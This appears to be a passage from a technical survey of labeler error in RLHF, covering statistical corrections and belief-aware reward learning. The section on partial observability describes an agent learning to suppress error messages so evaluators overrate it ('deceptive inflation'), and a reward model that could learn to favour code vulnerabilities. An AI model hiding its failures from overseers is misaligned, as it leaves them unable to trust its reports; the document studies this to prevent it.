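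### When labelers mistake fluency for correctness

Now suppose that the learner measures C and F exactly, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the labelers never slip. They want correct answers and nothing else, but they can't observe correctness directly. They rate each answer by its believed correctness,

B = λC + (1 − λ)F

where λ is between 0 and 1. Regressing their ratings on C and F gives weights of exactly λ and 1 − λ. With λ = 0.6, the learner rewards fluency with a weight of 0.4, although nobody values it.

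This can reverse the ranking of two answers. An answer with C = 0.8 and F = 0.1 gets a rating of 0.52, while a worse but more fluent answer with C = 0.5 and F = 0.9 gets 0.66. Under the learned reward, raising fluency by 0.3 adds as much as raising correctness by 0.2.

Real readers can be about this easy to mislead. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated how accurate they thought chatbot answers were, with each answer marked as high or low confidence. Answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so if the confidence marking plays the role of F, λ was about one half.

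If we know λ and it is above zero, we can undo the mistake. Solving for correctness gives

C = [B − (1 − λ)F] / λ

For the smoother answer, this gives (0.66 − 0.36)/0.6 = 0.5, the correct value. Dividing by λ also magnifies any random noise in the ratings, by a factor of 1.7 at λ = 0.6 and 10 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0 the ratings equal F, so they contain no information about correctness beyond what fluency provides.

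Usually, however, we don't know λ, and we also don't know that labelers value only correctness. Let their true values be v_C for correctness and v_F for fluency. They rate an answer v_C · B + v_F · F, so the regression finds

weight on C = λ · v_C

weight on F = (1 − λ) · v_C + v_F

There are two weights and three unknowns. The table shows what different values of λ would imply about the labelers' values if the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

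| Assumed λ | Value of correctness, v_C | Value of fluency, v_F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Every row fits the ratings perfectly. In the last row, labelers recognize correctness without error and really like fluent writing. In the first row, they dislike fluent writing, so a developer who assumed λ = 0.5 when it is actually 0.6 would train the model to write badly. If λ is zero, knowing it does not help separate v_C from v_F, because the weight on C is zero whatever v_C is, and the weight on F gives only the sum v_C + v_F.

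Xu, Zeng and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a common way of correcting language-model judges (*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, 2026). The method adds a term for elaborate wording to a Bradley-Terry model and estimates it together with each answer's quality. But adding some amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from the wording term leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the fit was identical whatever the size of the wording term, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not resolve the ambiguity. The reported correction comes from the prior, which assumes that elaborate answers are no better on average.

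That assumption was true by construction in Xu and colleagues' main test, where each answer combined true and false statements. The correction raised the share of the five best answers found by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap judges, and made no difference for the strongest models. On other datasets, where longer answers tended to be better, it made the rankings worse.

To fix this, they show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so any preference between them must come from the wording. This measures the size of the wording effect, but calling it a bias assumes that the wording has no value for the reader. That assumption is reasonable for empty filler, but a clearer explanation may be a real improvement.

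### What reveals the size of the error

The correction needs a number that the main data do not contain, such as λ or the reliability ratio. There are three standard ways to get it.

**Validation samples** contain both the true quantity and the measured one. To estimate λ, a project could ask its labelers whether they believe each answer is correct, rather than which answer they like, and have experts determine whether the same answers are correct. Regressing the stated beliefs on C and F gives λ directly, because the question doesn't involve the labelers' values.

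**Repeated measurements** let us estimate the reliability ratio without knowing the true values, if the errors are independent. If W₁ and W₂ each equal C plus separate noise, the noise does not contribute to their covariance, so their correlation equals the reliability ratio.

This fails if part of the error stays the same each time. Suppose each measurement is C + u + e, where u is a stable misjudgment and e is fresh noise, and all three have variance 1. The true reliability is 1/3, but the correlation between repeats is 2/3 because both repeats include u, which is then counted as part of the truth. If attenuation has cut a slope to a third of its true size, the correction would raise it only to half.

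*A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) describes this problem in food diaries. People misreport their diet in ways that depend on what they really eat, and they repeat the error in the next diary. Researchers cannot tell from repeated diaries how large this error is, so Keogh and White recommend repeating the analysis under a range of assumed values, as in the table for λ above. The alternative, according to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, is to measure some participants with a different reference instrument, such as a chemical marker of intake.

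For labelers, averaging many ratings of the same answer removes the slips and leaves λC + (1 − λ)F. The language-model judges that Zhang and Martinez studied come close to this extreme. On the balanced dataset, even unlimited repeats would be worth less than two independent judgments.

An **instrumental variable** shifts the true quantity, is unrelated to the measurement error, and affects the outcome only through the true quantity. The slope is then the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the measurement. For example, a developer could insert a factual error into a random half of the answers without altering the style. If this lowers the noisy fact-checker's average score by 0.5 and the labelers' average rating by 0.3, the slope of the ratings on correctness is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Random noise in the fact-checker's scores averages out, so it doesn't attenuate the slope.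 But the edit must not make the answer less fluent, because that could also lower the ratings.

The instrument recovers the effect of correctness on the labelers' ratings. In the fluency example, that effect is λ = 0.6, although labelers actually place a value of 1 on correctness. The instrument therefore corrects for noise in the learner's feature but not for the labelers' misconception.

### Regression calibration and SIMEX

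Regression calibration replaces the noisy measurement with the best guess of the true quantity:

1. Using a validation sample or repeats, regress the true quantity (or the second measurement) on the first measurement and the other features.
2. For every item in the main data, use this regression to predict the true quantity.
3. Fit the outcome model with the predictions in place of the measurements.
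4. Repeat all of this on resampled data to get a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from step 1.

With a single noisy feature, this is the same as dividing the fitted slope by the reliability ratio. The correction is exact in linear models and approximate in logistic ones, and it requires that the error not depend on the outcome. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) applies it to a model of how people use AI systems, where attenuation had reduced the estimated effects by 12 to 19%. According to the paper, the correction may overshoot when the relationship is strongly nonlinear.

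Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) instead makes the problem worse on purpose, to see how the estimate responds:

1. Add artificial noise to the measurements, with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the variance of the existing error.
2. Refit the model about 100 times at each level and average the estimates.
3. Draw a curve through the averages and extend it back to the point where the total error would be zero.

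*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) applies both methods to records of pregnant women. With one blood pressure reading per woman, a 10 mmHg increase was associated with a 1.18 μmol/L rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Four readings taken half an hour apart gave an estimated reliability of 0.6 for a single reading. Regression calibration raised the estimated rise in creatinine to 2.04, and simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) raised it to 1.67. With regression calibration, the 95% interval widened from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

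In their simulations, regression calibration had a median bias of 0.8% and SIMEX one of −19%. SIMEX's choice of extrapolation curve can explain a bias of about this size. With a reliability of 0.6, the fitted slopes at the five noise levels are 60%, 50%, 43%, 38% and 33% of the true slope. Extending a quadratic curve through these points to zero error gives about 85% of the true slope. Both procedures treat the error as random, so neither would detect that labelers confuse fluency with correctness.

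### Correcting an estimate with a random gold sample

The methods above require a description of how the errors arise. Two more recent methods don't, but they need gold labels for a random sample of the items of interest.

In prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a cheap judgment f is available for every item, and the true label Y is known for only a few. To estimate the average of Y, take the average cheap judgment over N items without gold labels and subtract its average error on n items with them:

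estimate = (1/N) Σ f_i − (1/n) Σ (f_j − Y_j)

If the reviewers accept 65% of a large batch, and a gold-labeled sample shows that they accept 15 percentage points too many, the estimate is 50%. It doesn't matter whether they err at random or accept every confident wrong answer, because a random sample contains their mistakes in the right proportions on average. Survey statisticians have long used this as the difference estimator. Its variance is

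Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N

and the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this.

The first term is small when the cheap judgments are accurate. For the reviewers, Var(f − Y) is 0.2275, only slightly below the true labels' variance of 0.25. With 200 gold labels and 1,000 other verdicts, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, slightly larger than the 3.5 points from the gold labels alone.

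*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the reviewers' verdicts an adjustable weight, estimated from the data. The best weight here is about 0.46, which lowers the standard error to 3.1 points. The gain is much larger with better labelers. If they accepted 97% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, 200 gold labels and 10,000 verdicts would give a standard error of 1.5 points even without the adjustable weight. Matching that with gold labels alone would take about 1,100 of them.

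The judgments must not come from a model trained on the same gold labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the errors would then look too small and the intervals would be too narrow.

The approach also works for medians and regression coefficients. For a regression, the learner computes the gradient of the loss with the cheap labels and subtracts the average error in that gradient, estimated from the gold-labeled examples. A Bradley-Terry model with fixed features is a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features, so the method can correct its weights. In the fluency example, if the gold labels record what the labelers would choose knowing the truth, the weight on fluency would go to zero without anyone estimating λ. The guarantee covers convex problems like this one but doesn't extend to training a whole neural network.

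Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, reaches a similar result by building a corrected outcome for each item. The researcher decides the probability π with which each item gets a gold label, then trains a model g to predict the gold label from the cheap label and other information. To keep the two separate, g never makes predictions for items it was trained on. The corrected outcome is

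Ỹ = g + (G/π) · (Y − g)

where G is 1 if the item got a gold label and 0 otherwise. Suppose g gives a wrong answer a 0.8 probability of being correct and π is 0.1. Nine times out of ten the answer gets no gold label and Ỹ = 0.8. One time in ten it does, and Ỹ = 0.8 + 10 · (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. The average is 0.9 · 0.8 − 0.1 · 7.2 = 0, the true label. The same cancellation occurs for any g, however bad.

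A single Ỹ is therefore useless as a label, but an average or regression that uses Ỹ as its outcome is correct in large samples. For an average over n items, the variance is

(1/n) · { Var(Y) + E[ (1 − π)/π · (Y − g)² ] }

so better predictions again give more precise estimates. The probability π can vary between items, which lets a project check suspicious answers more often, provided that every π is known and above zero.

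Egami and colleagues tested this by estimating how common each category was, using language-model labels and 100 gold labels per dataset. The table shows the typical error of each estimate (the root mean squared error, in percentage points) and how often the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value.

| Task | Accuracy of the language model | Error, uncorrected | Error, gold labels only | Error, design-based | Uncorrected intervals containing the truth |
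|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.6% |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67.2% |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.0% |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 17.4% |

The design-based intervals contained the true value 94 to 96% of the time on all four tasks. The uncorrected estimate was closest for emotion, where the model's mistakes largely canceled out, but a researcher without gold labels could not have known that. When the language model was poor, the correction did little better than using the gold labels alone. Even when labels were 90% accurate in a simulated regression, only 40% of the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value.

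These methods assume nothing about the cheap labels, but they treat the gold labels as true. If the experts also mistake fluency for correctness, the corrected estimate converges on the experts' opinion. The methods also correct only averages and coefficients, not the labels on individual answers.

### Error rates from another population

A project may be tempted to take error rates from earlier work instead of buying new gold labels, because measuring the rates afresh often saves no human labeling. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that, on one benchmark, correcting a language-model judge's verdicts could require fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model.

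But an error rate depends on both the labelers and the items. In the version of the running example where reviewers accept every confident wrong answer and reject all other wrong answers, their false acceptance rate is 40% because 40% of the wrong answers are confident. If 70% of the wrong answers in a new batch are confident, the rate rises to 70%, although the reviewers have not changed. With half of the answers correct, they now accept 80% of the batch. Applying the old rates gives an estimate of (0.80 − 0.40)/0.50 = 80% correct, when the true figure is 50%.

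In general, if the false acceptance rate has risen by d, the estimate is too high by

(share of wrong answers) · d / (assumed gap between the two acceptance rates)

Here that is 0.5 · 0.3/0.5 = 0.3. The smaller the gap, the more a given change in the error rate distorts the result.

A change in the share of correct answers does not by itself harm the error-rate correction. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the correction's average bias stayed below 0.007 when that share varied in the calibration data, while a method that converts judge scores directly into expected quality was off by as much as 0.14. The mix of items among the correct answers and among the wrong ones does affect the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) names length, style and type of prompt as features that could change a judge's error rates between datasets.

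A judge's error rates also depend on which model it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology exam questions. Its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers differed by 38 percentage points when Qwen 2.5 7B had written the answers, but by 9 points when Gemma 3 12B had. On math questions, the gaps were 52 and 40 points. On the biology questions, using one model's error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

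A bigger calibration sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that more calibration data would narrow the interval around its own corrected comparison but would not show that the error rates apply to the target. Some studies use error rates from a different population without testing whether they carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how well a language model detects that two peer-review comments make the same point, using pairs that included AI reviews. It then applied the rates to pairs of human reviews, and it calls their carrying over "a plausible but untested assumption".

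Choosing which comparisons to label can also change the population. Suppose a judge favors long responses, and in the calibration data the longer response is the more factual one half the time. The judge's bias then doesn't affect the learned weight on factuality. If an algorithm later selects mostly comparisons where the longer response is also more factual, part of the preference for length ends up in that weight. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects comparisons so that the effects of length and factuality can be estimated separately. In tests with 17 judges, this reduced the estimated loss from training on the wrong reward by 29% compared with a selection rule that ignored the overlap.

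The remedy is to draw the gold sample at random from the population in question. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of views on Pinterest goes to content that breaks the rules. The language model that labels the content may err more often on risky or popular posts, so they measure its error rates on a subsample from the same random draw as the main estimate. If one view in a thousand is a violation, even a false positive rate of 0.1% means about half of the detected violations are false.

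Each round of RLHF training can change the model's answers and, with them, the labelers' error rates, as in the QuALITY experiment by Wen and colleagues. The developer therefore has to draw a new gold sample each time.

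## Modeling what the labeler believes

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of it. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed on video to be holding the ball, so people gave the hand positive feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this case to argue that developers should model what labelers thought they were judging.

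An error matrix treats the praise as a "good" label on a bad clip. Reversing the label would stop the learner from rewarding the trick, but it would also discard the evidence that people like to see the hand grasp the ball. Lang and Forré instead credit the praise to the grasp that people believed they saw. The learner can then reward real grasps, which it can recognize from the simulator's record of where the hand and ball were.

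This requires a belief model, an error model that specifies what a labeler believes is present in what they see. The fluency example in the previous section contained a simple one, in which labelers wanted only correct answers but mistook λC + (1 − λ)F for an answer's correctness.

### Evidence that beliefs change feedback

Reward learning usually assumes that labelers know how the environment works. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomized trial with 211 people to test whether changing what labelers know about the environment changes their feedback.

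Participants helped to plan a route for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Each map was a grid of 6 by 12 tiles. On stable ground, the elf could safely walk along the edge of a hole. On slippery ground, the elf had a one-in-three chance of slipping on each tile next to a hole, so a detour was better. The maps showed either dry grass or ice and snow. Participants then read a randomly assigned instruction that described the ground as either stable and safe or extremely slippery. The goal stayed the same, and participants never saw the elf walk, so they could not revise their beliefs by watching.

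After reading the instruction, participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave three types of feedback, on five maps each:

- **Comparisons:** they chose the better of two routes.
- **Corrections:** they dragged points on a proposed route to change it.
- **Interventions:** they placed obstacles that stopped the elf and forced a new plan.

The researchers scored the feedback by how much the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. They then split the instruction's effect on this score into an indirect effect, which runs through rated danger, and a direct effect, which is the remainder. To get the indirect effect, they multiplied the instruction's effect on rated danger by the effect of rated danger on the feedback score. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the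 indirect effects.

| | Grass | Ice and snow |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "safe" instruction on rated danger | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Effect of rated danger on feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Indirect effect of the instruction | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Direct effect of the instruction | −0.48 | −0.66 |

People who believed the ground was safe gave feedback that favored routes near the edge. A learner that assumed everyone knew the ground was stable would conclude that people who had read the other instruction prefer longer routes. The effects did not differ significantly between the three types of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not solve the problem. However, a trial of this size could miss small differences.

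Rated danger mediates only part of the instruction's total effect, about 56% on grass and 33% on ice. Some participants may simply have done what the instruction seemed to suggest. A single five-point rating is also a noisy measure of belief, so part of the belief's effect may show up as a direct effect of the instruction, as with the noisy fact-checker in the previous section. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the beliefs, so the evidence that beliefs affect feedback is weaker than the evidence that instructions affect beliefs.

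About 97% of the participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, most of them undergraduates. The task was a simple grid world with blunt instructions, and real misconceptions are often subtler. Labelers might also correct their beliefs when they see the outcome, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that someone who always blocks the route along the edge will never learn that it is safe.

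Other beliefs matter too. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) that people's preferences depend on what they think the AI system can do.

### When the labeler sees only part of what happened

A labeler can also be wrong about what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees an observation o, such as a log file, and has to guess which trajectory t, or complete sequence of events, produced it. If G(t) is the true value of a trajectory, the evaluator judges the observation by its expected value:

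apparent value of o = Σ_t P(t | o) · G(t)

Here P(t | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to trajectory t after seeing o. The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with apparent values in place of true ones.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package. Suppose installing the driver earns 1 point and a failed CUDA installation loses 5. If the log shows the failure, the evaluator values the trajectory at −4. But the agent can suppress error messages, so that the log shows only the driver installation. The evaluator might then think there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried to install CUDA. The apparent value is 0.1 · (−4) + 0.9 · 1 = 0.5. Since the evaluator prefers this log, standard RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues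 call this **deceptive inflation**, meaning that the agent looks better to the evaluator by making them overestimate its results more.

The opposite problem, **overjustification**, arises when evaluators are suspicious. Successfully installing NumPy, another package, leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the user finds annoying. If the evaluator assumes that no trace means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to turn on detailed logging, so the evaluator no longer underestimates the agent but the user is worse off.

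Suppose standard RLHF produces a policy that looks best but isn't. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must then occur, provided that each trajectory always produces the same observation and the truly best policy looks worse. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. This difference is larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, because the best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

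If the learner has P(t | o), it can look for a G whose apparent values match the evaluator's choices, but sometimes many fit. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. It could give a huge reward to success with error suppression and a low reward to success without it, and still predict every choice correctly.

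Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of these tasks, using a simulated evaluator. The table shows what the agent learned to do under standard RLHF and when the learning algorithm was given the evaluator's beliefs.

| Evaluator's belief on seeing a silent log | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a hidden CUDA failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
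| 90% chance of a hidden CUDA failure | Installs CUDA, showing errors | Skips CUDA (best) |
| 90% chance that NumPy is installed | Skips NumPy | Installs NumPy with normal logging (best) |
| 10% chance that NumPy is installed | Installs NumPy with detailed logging | Installs NumPy with normal logging (best) |

Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. However, the feedback in both CUDA cases leaves the reward ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. The evaluator followed the assumed model exactly, and the learner had the exact choice probabilities, so these results are a check of the theory rather than evidence about real labelers.

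The learner's model of the evaluator's beliefs doesn't have to be perfect. If a correct model would leave no ambiguity about the evaluator's values, small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. The errors in the inferred values grow as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous, much as dividing by a small λ magnified errors in the fluency example.

The main obstacle is that P(t | o) requires a probability for every possible sequence of events. Nobody who skims a log of several thousand lines assigns all these probabilities, and a developer could not write them down.

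### True and believed features

Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with features, such as "the hand grasps the ball" or "the code is simple". Each feature i has a true strength s_i(x) in a trajectory x, a believed strength b_i(o) in what the labeler sees, and a value v_i to the labeler. Then

true value of x = Σ_i s_i(x) · v_i

rating of o = Σ_i b_i(o) · v_i

The values are the same in both equations, so labelers may be wrong about what is present but not about what they want. In the misleading robot video, the grasp has a true strength of 0 and a believed strength of 1, so the rating reveals the value of a grasp. The learner has both sets of strengths and must infer the values.

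Let B be a matrix with a row for each item the labeler has rated and a column for each feature, containing the believed strengths. Let S be a similar matrix of true strengths, with a row for every possible trajectory. The ratings are then B · v and the true values are S · v. If we change v by some amount d for which B · d = 0, all the ratings stay the same, so the feedback cannot rule out the change. It matters only if it alters the true value of some trajectory. Lang and Forré therefore define the **ambiguity** as the set of differences in true value that the feedback cannot reveal:

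ambiguity = { S · d : B · d = 0 }

If the developer already knows something about the labeler's values, only changes d that respect this knowledge count.

A belief model is **complete** when any allowed change in the labeler's values that would affect the true value of some trajectory would also affect at least one rating. Formally, B · d = 0 must imply S · d = 0 for every allowed d, which means the ambiguity contains only zero.

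If the developer knows nothing about the values in advance, this is the same as saying that the true strengths of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the believed strengths of rated items:

s(x) = Σ_j z_j(x) · b(o_j)

The weights z_j(x) can be negative. Multiplying both sides by the values gives

true value of x = Σ_j z_j(x) · (rating of o_j)

So the learner can use the labeler's ratings of things they have seen, including some they misjudged, to calculate the true value of a trajectory that the labeler would misjudge.

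In the fluency example, an answer with true strengths (C, F) has believed strengths (λC + (1 − λ)F, F). If λ is known to be 0.6, two answers are usually enough to determine both values. If λ is zero, every row of B is (F, F). Adding d = (1, −1) to the values then leaves every rating unchanged but changes each answer's true value by C − F, so the model is not complete.

### A missed vulnerability

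Lang and Forré illustrate ambiguity with a reviewer who rates pieces of code. Four features matter, and the rows of the table are the rows of B. The numbers are only illustrative, since a program with a syntax error would hardly be valid.

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

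Block 4 really contains a vulnerability, so its true strengths are (1, 0, 0, 1), but the reviewer doesn't notice it.

Suppose the reviewer's values are −10 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. The ratings of the four blocks are then 1, 4, 0 and 3. From block 4, a learner could infer that validity is worth 3. Subtracting this from the ratings of blocks 1 and 2 gives −2 for a syntax error and 1 for simplicity. The rating of block 3 is consistent with these values, because 3 · (−2) + 2 · 3 = 0.

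The ratings don't determine the value of a vulnerability, because its column in B contains only zeros. Since B · d = 0 for d = (1, 0, 0, 0), adding any multiple of d to the values leaves the ratings unchanged, so +10 fits as well as −10. With +10, the learner would score block 4 at 13, when its true value is −7. A language model trained on that reward would learn to insert vulnerabilities.

A learner without a belief model would attribute block 4's rating to its true features. Since the block gets a 3 and validity is worth 3, it would conclude that the reviewer doesn't mind vulnerabilities. This is less dangerous than concluding that vulnerabilities are worth +10, but a learner with a belief model could at least detect that the data are insufficient to determine how the reviewer values them.

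A fifth block has the same true strengths as block 4, but this time the reviewer notices the vulnerability. Its row in B is (1, 0, 0, 1) and its rating is −10 + 3 = −7. Subtracting the value of validity gives −10 for a vulnerability. With this block added, no nonzero d satisfies B · d = 0, so the ambiguity is gone, even though the reviewer is still wrong about block 4.

Without a belief model, the fifth block helps only partly. Blocks 4 and 5 have identical true features but ratings of 3 and −7. A least-squares fit averages the two ratings and estimates the value of a vulnerability at −5 instead of −10. If the reviewer noticed only one vulnerability in five, the estimate would be −2, and more ratings of the same kind would not change it.

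The correction depends on knowing which vulnerability the reviewer noticed. If the developer mixed up blocks 4 and 5, the least-squares estimate would be about +9. The developer could avoid this mix-up by having reviewers list the problems they find along with their ratings.

Prior knowledge can sometimes replace a missing observation. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories that differ in four features, and three stories are enough because the developer knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. Similarly, in the example of the missed vulnerability, the first four blocks would be enough if we knew that the reviewer disliked vulnerabilities five times as much as syntax errors.

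All this assumes that the labeler's values for each feature add up. A reviewer who cares about simplicity only when the code works does not fit the model, unless "simple and working" is a separate feature.

### Covering models

A developer rarely knows which features a labeler thinks in. Lang and Forré show that the developer's features don't have to match the labeler's, as long as the developer's belief model **covers** the labeler's true one. This means that for any values the labeler might have, some values in the developer's model produce the same ratings and the same true values of trajectories. If the covering model is also complete, any values in it that reproduce the ratings give the true value of every trajectory.

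For example, suppose the reviewer thinks only of "security holes", while the developer's model has separate features for database injections and memory errors. The developer's model covers the reviewer's because it can give both features the same value.

However, the extra detail means that a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. If the reviewer has noticed injections but never a memory error, the true model may be complete, since it has one value for both, while the developer's model still lacks a value for memory errors. The developer must either find a memory error that the reviewer notices or assume that the two features have equal value.

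Lang and Forré work through a case like this in which a hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from the side and cannot see how far away the hand and the button are. If the developer's model has a separate reward for pressing in each arrangement of hand and button, it covers the evaluator's beliefs but is ambiguous. Adding 1 to the reward for one arrangement and subtracting 1 from the reward for its mirror image changes nothing that the evaluator can see. Requiring arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other to have the same reward removes the ambiguity. The model still covers the evaluator's beliefs, as long as the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation.

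### Taking the features from a large model

Writing down features by hand is possible for a small grid or four blocks of code. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that belief models need hand-specified belief states, which do not carry over to the open-ended tasks that AI agents perform.

Lang and Forré propose to take the features from a foundation model, a large network such as a language model, instead. As it processes a text, a language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of them. The procedure would be:

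1. Give the material that the labeler saw to a version of the model that understands it as the labeler does, and record the activations. These play the role of believed strengths.
2. Find weights for the activations that predict the labeler's ratings.
3. Give the full trajectory to the most capable version of the model, and record its activations. These play the role of true strengths.
4. Apply the weights from step 2 to these activations, and use the result as the reward.

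Researchers don't have to name the labeler's features if one fixed set of weighted sums converts the capable model's activations into true strengths and the other version's activations into believed strengths.

The hard part is step 1. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to get a version that shares the labeler's understanding.

The simplest approach works when labelers lack information rather than ability. For example, if an error message never reached the log, even a very capable labeler couldn't work out exactly what it said. The same model can then be used in both steps, reading only the log in step 1 and the full record in step 3. The only difference from standard RLHF is that the reward model learns from the same material the labelers saw. This approach might not help with the reviewer who missed the vulnerability, because a capable model could find the vulnerability in the same code.

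For such cases, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or fine-tuning it to do so. They also suggest using an earlier training checkpoint of the model, which might be too weak to notice what the labeler missed. But a weak model may miss different things than a person would. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin and Bauer, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models' mistakes on math problems did not match those of students.

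The activations also have to be varied enough for the belief model to be complete. At a minimum, labelers must sometimes notice each kind of problem that can occur. If no labeler ever recognizes a certain kind of vulnerability, we can't learn how much labelers would dislike it, even with a better language model.

Comparisons add another difficulty because they determine ratings only up to a constant. Lang and Forré's guarantee for comparisons requires the total strength of all features to be the same for every item, which is not generally true of activations. They leave open how much this matters in practice.

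### Can a model adopt a labeler's beliefs?

Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, and no one appears to have published an experiment that tests the whole procedure. But several studies from 2026 are relevant to step 1.

Yeltekin and Bauer asked 13 language models to answer questions about short programs as if they had a particular misconception, such as believing that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and". The 60 questions covered 30 misconceptions. Claude Opus 5 gave the answer that fits the misconception 97% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%. Qwen3-coder, a model specialized for programming, did so only 45% of the time, compared with 87% for a general model of the same size. Qwen3-coder usually gave the correct answer instead.

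The models could also infer a misconception from the mistakes it causes. Given one wrong answer and a list of all 30 misconceptions, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the misconception behind the answer 98% of the time. This ability might help developers find out what their labelers believe, although real mistakes would not come with a list of possible causes.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that language models playing students tend to drop a misconception at any hint of a correction and answer from their own knowledge. Prompting alone did little to prevent this, but training specifically against it helped substantially.

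These studies examined models' answers, but the proposal depends on activations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and examined both their answers and their activations. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They applied it to statements the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as Darwin's belief that an invisible "aether" carries light.

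After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the historical figure 98% of the time. But the probe's score for the figure's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting also barely changed the model's representation of truth. Training the model on a description of the character's worldview, a more intensive method, raised the score by 0.12.

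If prompting a model to think like a labeler works the same way, the activations in step 1 would represent the vulnerability the labeler missed. The procedure would then attribute the labeler's rating to the true features, as a learner without a belief model does. During the role-play, however, the probe gave higher scores to falsehoods the figure would have believed than to similar falsehoods the figure would have rejected, so the activations contain some information about the figure's beliefs. It is also unclear whether results for historical beliefs apply to a reviewer's oversights.

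Stronger training has a different problem, because step 4 applies weights learned from one version of the model to another. The largest shift that Sturgeon and colleagues measured, 0.28, came from training that made the model broadly misaligned. That training also rotated the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. The new direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original (1 would mean no rotation). Weights learned from a model that has changed this much may not mean the same thing in the original model.

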